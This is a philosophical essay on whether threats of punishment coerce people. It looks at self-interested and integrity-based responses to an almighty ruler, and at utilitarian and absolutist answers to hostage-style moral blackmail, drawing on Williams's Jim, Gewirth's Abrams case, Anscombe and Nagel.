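Philosophers disagree about whether the prospect of hell is a threat. Gillham (2020), in *Threats, Coercion, and Willingness to Damn*, finds that it is one by Nozick's account and by Grant Lamond's similar account. It is not one by Harry Frankfurt's account, which requires a threat to come with an unfair demand, because Gillham thinks it is fair of God to ask people not to sin. If an almighty ruler's demands were unfair, the prospect of punishment would be a threat by Frankfurt's account too.

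Frankfurt holds that a threat is coercive only if it puts so much pressure on the victim that he could not reasonably have done anything else. Gillham's example is a mafia don who will kill a man unless he launders money. The man can't reasonably refuse, because the don will carry out the threat. Gillham argues that hell is different, partly because, on the view he defends, hell exists but nobody ever goes there. That reason doesn't apply to a ruler whose punishment is certain, and such a ruler is much more like the don.

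Gillham's other reason is that many people who believe in hell sin anyway, so the pressure can't be irresistible. But those people may have doubts or hope that God will forgive them, and the almighty ruler's subjects can't do either. The fact that some people refuse a demand also doesn't show that refusing was reasonable. By Frankfurt's standard, then, the almighty ruler probably coerces the people who obey it out of fear. Nozick added that a threat has to succeed to count as coercion, so if the ruler sent Mill to hell for refusing, it would have threatened him without coercing him.

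A coercive threat might still be justified. Gillham describes a loving father who has tried everything to get his child off heroin and finally threatens to have the child jailed. He thinks a perfect God might likewise use the threat of hell to get people to do what is best for them. The comparison works better for making the threat than for carrying it out. Prison might help an addict recover, but an endless punishment leaves no time afterward for its victim to benefit. Even if the ruler's motives were good, a person deciding whether to obey would face the same sacrifices and the same punishment.

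### What a self-interested person should do

Someone who cares only about her own welfare should obey if obedience will keep her safe, but the ruler's power doesn't assure her that it will. As with an overwhelmingly strong state, nobody can punish the ruler for breaking its word. Geach's remark about gods who lie also applies, because a promise of safety is worthless if the ruler may be lying.

The God of Hobbes's *Leviathan* is not very reassuring either, because someone who obeys such a ruler's every command might still suffer. In the Bible, Job loses almost everything, and his friends assume he must have sinned. As Hobbes reads the story, God confirms that Job was innocent and justifies the suffering by his power alone.

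But she needs very little assurance. Since the ruler is certain to punish her if she refuses, obeying can't make punishment any more likely. This is an important difference from Pascal's wager, where a rival god might punish people for obeying. Even if the ruler torments 99 out of 100 people who obey it, obedience lowers her risk by one percentage point, which is worth any finite cost when the punishment is unlimited. (If the punishment is infinite, this comparison needs infinite numbers like Ord's.)

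She has no reason to obey if the ruler torments everyone regardless, if it treats obedient people even worse than disobedient ones, or if its commands are as bad for her as the punishment. A ruler that wants obedience from self-interested people has to make obeying better for them than disobeying. Parfit's threat-fulfiller faced the same limit on his island.

### How much integrity would have to weigh

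Many people care about more than their own welfare. Suppose a woman would regard praising a wicked ruler as a betrayal of her convictions, and let v be the weight she gives to that betrayal. If obedience guarantees safety, she should refuse when c + v is greater than H.

Suppose, for example, that v is equivalent to 30 years of misery and that obeying has no other costs. She should then defy a ruler that threatens her with 20 years and obey one that threatens her with 40. Even if she is far braver than most people, no finite v is large enough to justify defying a ruler that threatens her with endless misery.

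She could give her integrity infinite weight, but then she would be a fanatic about it and could never accept a job, however good, that might tempt her to lie. Even infinite weight might not protect her from the ruler. If v is ω in Ord's arithmetic, a ruler that makes every day of the punishment bad enough can raise H to 2ω.

Bounded utility makes defiance easier to defend. Suppose a person's utility can't fall below −1, and she rates endless punishment with her integrity intact at −0.8 and safety without her integrity at −0.9. She should refuse to obey, and the ruler can't change her mind just by lengthening the punishment, because it is already endless. But her defence depends on the kind of lower bound that Beckstead and Thomas found implausible.

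She might also refuse to weigh her integrity against anything. Geach describes a view, which he traces to Aristotle and the philosopher Philippa Foot, that a virtuous person doesn't deliberate about when to commit adultery because she has already ruled it out. On this view, choosing to be virtuous only when it is safe amounts to choosing not to have the virtue. Geach reports that Foot defends the view by arguing that people need virtues to live well in a dangerous world, where courage may get someone killed but cowards die too.

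That defence fails under an almighty ruler that punishes people for their virtues. Only the coward is safe there, so a self-interested person would do better to get rid of her integrity, much as Kavka's good leaders had reason to corrupt themselves. She can still refuse to praise the ruler because she thinks praising it would be wrong, but she can't say that refusing is good for her.

### Whether defiance is irrational

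Whether her defiance is irrational or only very harmful to her depends on what rationality requires. *Is It Rational to Reject God?* (Ho, 2025) distinguishes structural rationality, which means that a person's beliefs, aims and actions fit together, from substantive rationality, which means that she responds correctly to the reasons she has. Someone who prefers hell to dishonest praise, and chooses hell, is structurally rational. Whether she is also substantively rational depends on whether integrity is a good enough reason to accept endless punishment.

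Ho claims more boldly that rejecting God can be rational in both senses. Thomas Talbott had argued that nobody could freely reject God with a clear view of what they were doing, because God is the source of human happiness. He compared such a rejection to a boy thrusting his hand into a fire for no reason and holding it there, screaming. Ho replies that some people's idea of happiness includes conflicting aims. Abraham could be happy only if he both obeyed God and protected Isaac, and he couldn't do both. Ho thinks it is rational to give up such an impossible happiness. He then argues that anyone who should reject her happiness should also reject God, on whom it depends.

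The last step is weak. Ho himself says that God can't be the source of an impossible happiness, so giving up such happiness is no reason to reject God. Abraham could resolve the conflict by giving up either aim, and the argument gives him no reason to keep Isaac and reject God. Ho also assumes that God is loving, doubts that hell is extremely painful, and thinks that a person who drops one of two conflicting aims may even feel relieved. These views would not comfort people subject to a ruler whose punishment has no limit.

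Mill's refusal is a better example than Abraham's conflict. Unlike Talbott's boy, Mill had a reason for accepting punishment. He would not call a being good when he didn't believe it was. Someone who shares that reason has to ask whether she would still prefer defiance after a thousand years of punishment, with no end in sight. Even if she expects to wish she had obeyed, she can defy the ruler without contradicting herself, since people sometimes stand by a principle when they expect to regret it. But she would be sacrificing her own welfare, which would be irrational if that were all she cared about.

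## A utilitarian threatened with harm to others

A threatener has to be able to harm someone who cares only about her own welfare in order to influence her. A utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally, so a threat to harm any stranger can influence her. The threatener may demand that she harm other people, and she then has to weigh one group of victims against another.

### Jim and the captain

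In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism and his fellow philosopher Bernard Williams attacked it. In Williams's best-known example, a botanist called Jim wanders into a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, picked at random, to discourage protests against the government. As a courtesy to a foreign guest, the captain invites Jim to shoot one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

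A utilitarian will say that Jim should shoot. In the compliance condition, p is 1, q is 0, H is twenty deaths and c is one death. Williams objected less to this answer than to how utilitarians reach it and how obvious they find it. If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference whether Jim kills someone or fails to stop Pedro from doing so. Williams called this doctrine negative responsibility, meaning that you are just as responsible for what you allow or fail to prevent as for what you do. If Jim refuses, the captives' relatives can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths.

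Williams thought this view of the case overlooks Pedro. Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim, "you leave me with no alternative". A utilitarian has to do whatever is best given what everyone else is going to do, so other people's plans, including vicious ones, can determine what he must do, even if it goes against the convictions he has built his life around. Williams considered this an attack on a person's integrity.

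He still thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. One possible reason is that shooting leaves nobody worse off, since Pedro would have killed the man anyway. If Jim picks a captive at random, each one's chance of survival rises from zero to 95%. By Nozick's baseline test, the captain is making an offer, because he would have had all twenty shot if Jim had never arrived. Refusing such offers as a policy would result in nineteen more deaths each time and deter no killings.

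### A tyrant who takes captives to get his way

Suppose instead that a tyrant wants a respected utilitarian to kill a dissident. He seizes twenty strangers and says he will shoot them unless she does it. If she refuses, he will leave the dissident alone. This is a threat, since the strangers would have been safe if he had not wanted something from her. Her victim would also lose more than Jim's, because the dissident, unlike Jim's captive, will survive if she refuses.

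*Moral Coercion* (Bazargan 2014) discusses a similar case with fifty hostages and a villain's innocent enemy. In moral coercion, a wrongdoer deliberately leaves someone with a choice between two harms to other people. The coerced person then has a moral reason to choose the lesser harm, which is what the wrongdoer wants. Other philosophers call such threats moral blackmail.

The tyrant has no hold over an egoist who lives safely abroad, however many strangers he shoots. But he can put pressure on a utilitarian anywhere in the world if he can get a message to her. If he is certain to keep his word and she considers only this case, she should accept any demand that costs fewer than twenty lives. He could have her kill nineteen people. If he wants more than that, he can seize more captives. (Yudkowsky's mugger doesn't even need real captives, because he threatens people he claims he could simulate.)

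Bazargan argues that coercion turns people's own aims against them. An adulterer's wish for secrecy makes him worse off, because a blackmailer couldn't threaten him with exposure if he didn't mind it. Similarly, the tyrant would have had no reason to seize the strangers if the utilitarian had not cared what happened to them, so her concern put them in danger.

### Demands that grow

A tyrant whose threat works will probably make another. In this invented example, he seizes twenty new strangers each time and doubles the number of people the utilitarian has to kill.

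| Demand | Deaths if she complies | Deaths if she refuses | Total she has killed if she always complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 20 | 7 |
| Fourth | 8 | 20 | 15 |
| Fifth | 16 | 20 | 31 |

Complying is better every time if she considers each demand alone, but by the end she has killed 31 people. If refusing the first demand would have convinced the tyrant to give up, only the first twenty strangers would have died.

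A utilitarian can reply that her theory already deals with this, since future deaths are among the consequences of complying today. Let s be the chance that refusing the first demand ends the threats. If it doesn't, suppose that the tyrant makes the other four demands anyway and she gives in to them, killing 30 people. Refusing the first demand is then better than always complying when

20 + (1 − s) × 30 < 31

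This requires s to be above 19/30, or about 63%. So a utilitarian who looks ahead may well refuse, but she needs good evidence that the tyrant will learn from her refusal.

A utilitarian has less reason to refuse a tyrant who keeps his demands small. If he demands that she kill one person each time, the break-even rule for ransoms implies that refusing is better only if it prevents more than 95% of his threats. He could therefore get her to kill more people in total by making repeated small demands than by making large ones.

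Williams thought utilitarians accept very weak evidence for remote effects like these when it lets them reach the respectable answer. He agreed that one person's act can encourage others to do the same, but insisted that a utilitarian must estimate this effect realistically. Jim's situation is so unusual that it is hard to imagine whom his example would influence. This objection is weaker in the tyrant's case, because the tyrant himself would learn from her compliance, and he has an obvious motive to repeat a threat that worked.

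### A rule or a character that refuses

A utilitarian might do better to decide in advance never to kill at a threatener's demand. She could defend this with rule utilitarianism, which judges an act by the consequences of a rule that everyone should act that way in similar circumstances. If a rule against killing innocent people under threat would prevent enough threats, she should follow it even when people die as a result.

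Another defence comes from the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who distinguished two levels of moral thinking in his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*. Hare argued that in everyday life people should follow fairly simple principles instilled by their upbringing, because they seldom have the time, knowledge or impartiality to calculate consequences well. When they can think calmly, they should choose the principles whose acceptance does the most good. A person raised this way would find it almost unthinkable to kill the dissident, and could not set that revulsion aside even when it does harm. A tyrant who knew this would have little reason to seize anyone.

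Both defences depend on what refusal prevents, so a threat whose refusal prevents nothing tests them hardest. Suppose the tyrant is dying, has no successor, and makes one last threat. Nobody else will ever learn of the threat or of her answer. He picked her name at random, so neither her reputation nor any prediction of her behaviour influenced his choice. Twenty people die if she refuses, and one dies if she complies.

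A rule utilitarian could tell her to follow the rule anyway. Smart called this "rule worship". Someone who accepts a rule out of concern for human happiness has no reason to keep it when they know breaking it would do more good. Even if it is better for everyone to follow the rule than for nobody to, she is deciding only whether to break it herself.

The rule utilitarian could instead add an exception for last, secret threats. But David Lyons argued in 1965 that whenever breaking a rule has the best consequences, those consequences are a reason to amend the rule. A rule amended to allow every such exception requires the same acts as act utilitarianism, the view that each act should be judged by its own consequences. A rule utilitarian might answer that tyrants would exploit the exception by keeping their threats secret and claiming that each was the last. That is a good reason not to announce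 the exception, but it does not show that she should refuse when the threat really is the last.

On Hare's view, she would probably refuse because of her upbringing. He could say that she has the best character for the world as it is, even though it leads her to do the wrong thing here. Parfit said much the same of his threat-ignorer, who benefits from her disposition until it gets her killed. Hare thought such cases are too rare and contrived to decide which principles people should live by, and that feelings formed in ordinary life are a poor guide to extraordinary cases. This may explain why complying seems wrong even if it isn't, but it doesn't give the utilitarian an argument that refusing is right.

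A utilitarian with no one left to deter can treat the tyrant like a flood that will drown twenty people unless she kills one. *Another Look at Moral Blackmail* (1984) argues that threats like this have the same structure as dilemmas about natural disasters, except that the victim has to predict what a free agent will do. It concludes that moral blackmail is more problematic. The difference matters to a utilitarian if the tyrant is harder to predict than a flood or might learn from her answer. Neither is true if she knows that he will keep his word and never make another threat.

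### Acts ruled out whatever the threat

Many philosophers deny that the utilitarian should compare the numbers at all. In her 1958 article *Modern Moral Philosophy*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that the Hebrew-Christian ethic forbids certain things "whatever consequences threaten", including choosing to kill the innocent for any purpose, however good. She added that the prohibition is so strict in order to keep people from being tempted by fear or hope of consequences. A tyrant's threat gives someone who accepts the prohibition no reason to kill an innocent person, even if the threat is secret and he will never make another.

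Anscombe also rejected negative responsibility. She held that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions, get no credit for the good consequences of those actions, and are not responsible for the bad consequences of their good actions. So if the utilitarian kills the dissident, she has committed murder and gets no credit for saving the twenty people, but if she refuses, she isn't responsible for their deaths.

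The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to explain why responsibility would fall on the threatener. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of lecture notes, describes his example, in which terrorists will destroy a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought that Abrams must refuse. He based this on what he called the principle of the intervening action, rather than on the difference between killing people and letting them die. If Abrams refuses, the city will be destroyed only if the terrorists knowingly choose to destroy it. Under this principle, their choice removes his moral responsibility for the deaths, so the deaths do not affect his duty to his mother.

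One problem with the principle is that it applies even when no one's rights are at stake. Suppose the terrorists had asked Abrams only to take off his hat. If he refused and they blew up the city, the principle would still clear him of responsibility, although he could have saved thousands of people without sacrificing anything. Another set of notes from Pomona College raises the further objection that the principle makes Abrams completely responsible if he gives in. He would be the last person to act before his mother's death, so the terrorists who forced the choice on him would apparently bear no responsibility for it.

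Bazargan takes a less extreme view of responsibility, on which someone who gives in to moral coercion can be liable for the harm she does, for example by owing compensation, even if she was morally required to give in. The coercer's wrongdoing does not by itself reduce her liability. If this is right, blaming the tyrant doesn't settle what she should do, since he is guilty of murder if he shoots the captives and shares the guilt for the dissident's death if she gives in.

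According to Pomona College, Gewirth favoured a "concrete absolutism" that takes consequences into account, including whether the terrorists are bluffing, whether they would spare the city even if Abrams obeyed, and whether giving in would encourage other groups. On this view, Abrams should also look for a deal that would save both his mother and the city. A utilitarian would raise the same considerations, since they bear on p, q and the choice of policy. Gewirth and the utilitarian disagree only when Abrams has checked all of this and still has to choose between his mother and the city.

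### Paying for clean hands with other people's lives

An obvious objection to refusing is that she avoids doing wrong herself while other people suffer for it. Geach imagines someone protesting, "Suppose the price of your precious integrity is a most fearful disaster!" He thought philosophers who base morality on the virtues had no adequate answer, and he relied instead on an almighty God to ensure that nobody faces a choice between forbidden acts through no fault of their own.

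Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972) gives two replies that do not depend on God. First, murder can damage a person's integrity only because there is already something wrong with it, so concern for moral purity cannot be the source of the prohibition. Second, it makes no sense to say that someone could be justified in sacrificing her moral integrity for a good enough cause. If killing the dissident were justified, she would keep her integrity by killing him. Any theory of right and wrong, including utilitarianism, tells people to do what will keep them morally pure, because that is the same as doing the right thing.

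Williams also argues that calling Jim squeamish or self-indulgent doesn't show that his belief that shooting would be wrong is false. Jim's horror at shooting someone expresses that belief. The accusation treats the horror as just an unpleasant experience, which would obviously matter less than nineteen lives.

These are good answers to the charge of selfishness, but they don't give the twenty captives a reason why a prohibition on killing one person should take priority over saving them. Nagel insists that the prohibition requires people to avoid committing murder whatever the consequences, not to prevent murder by any means necessary. If it were based on counting murders as especially bad outcomes, one murder could be justified by preventing several others.

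He tentatively suggests that the difference is what you could say to the person you harm. You can explain to someone on a sinking ship that you have to abandon him to rescue several others, but you can't say anything comparable to a prisoner while you torture him for the names of his friends. Jim could tell the man he shoots that he was going to die anyway and that his death will now save nineteen people. The dissident would be safe if the utilitarian refused, so she has much less to say to him. This may be why shooting seems easier to defend in Jim's case, although the numbers are almost the same.

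But the captives could also ask her to justify herself. Nagel's suggestion applies to what people do to others, not to what they fail to prevent, and a utilitarian will ask why she owes an explanation only to the dissident. Nagel admits that a utilitarian would be willing to explain himself to the person he harms, and would expect a reasonable person to accept the explanation. He thinks this misses the special relation you enter into with someone when you treat him horribly, but says the idea needs much more development.

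### One atrocity or torment for everyone

The prohibition is hardest to defend when refusing would lead to catastrophe. Suppose that an almighty ruler will torment all eight billion people on Earth for a year unless one person tortures a child to death, and that this atrocity is as bad as a million years of torment for one person. By the compliance condition, an act utilitarian should torture the child to death if this lowers the chance of the punishment by more than 1 in 8,000. If the torment would be endless, any ordinary reduction in its probability is enough. Like a self-interested subject of such a ruler, she needs very little assurance that obeying will prevent the punishment if refusing makes it certain, and she gains nothing from a policy of refusing if the ruler's later demands don't depend on that policy.

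Some utilitarians accept conclusions of this kind. Smart discussed a sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. He disliked the result, but admitted that a utilitarian could face a situation where he ought to be unjust. He hoped such situations would never arise. Anyone who accepts the conclusion about the sheriff will find it hard to reject the one about the ruler, where billions of people would suffer.

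Nagel thinks people should respect absolute prohibitions unless the utilitarian reasons for breaking them are overwhelmingly strong and extremely certain. In such cases, he says, a person may have no choice but to do something terrible, but "It does not become all right." According to Pomona College's *Nagel’s absolutism Notes for March 8*, he called these situations moral blind alleys, because anything the person does will be wrong. This view fits how many people would feel about torturing the child, but it offers little guidance to someone who has to decide, since she already knows that both options are terrible.

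Anscombe objected to using improbable cases like this. She thought that people who agree to do something dreadful in an imaginary emergency become readier to do or excuse similar things when there is no emergency. That is a reason to be careful with the example, but it doesn't show that the act utilitarian is wrong about what to do in it.

The ruler could demand another child every day, or order her to torment half of humanity to spare the other half. An act utilitarian should obey whenever the outcome of obeying is even slightly better than the threatened one, so she could end up helping to make the world almost as bad as the ruler had threatened to make it.

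Mill said he would go to hell before he would call a wicked god good, but only he would have suffered for refusing. Suppose the god threatened to send everyone else to hell as well. It demands only a few words of false praise, and refusing to lie when everyone would suffer for it seems much harder to defend than refusing to torture a child. But Anscombe's list of forbidden acts includes making a false profession of faith, so someone who accepts the whole list would have to let everyone suffer.

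An act utilitarian would say the words. She would also have trouble defending Mill's original refusal, because his own suffering counts as much as anyone else's. Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that a sacrifice is wasted if it does nothing to increase total happiness. By that standard, his defiance would have to benefit someone, perhaps by encouraging other people to stand up to tyrants. Most people who aren't utilitarians would say that he may give up his own happiness for a principle, since nobody else is harmed. That permission does not cover other people's happiness, so even someone brave enough to accept hell for herself faces the problem again once the ruler threatens somebody else.
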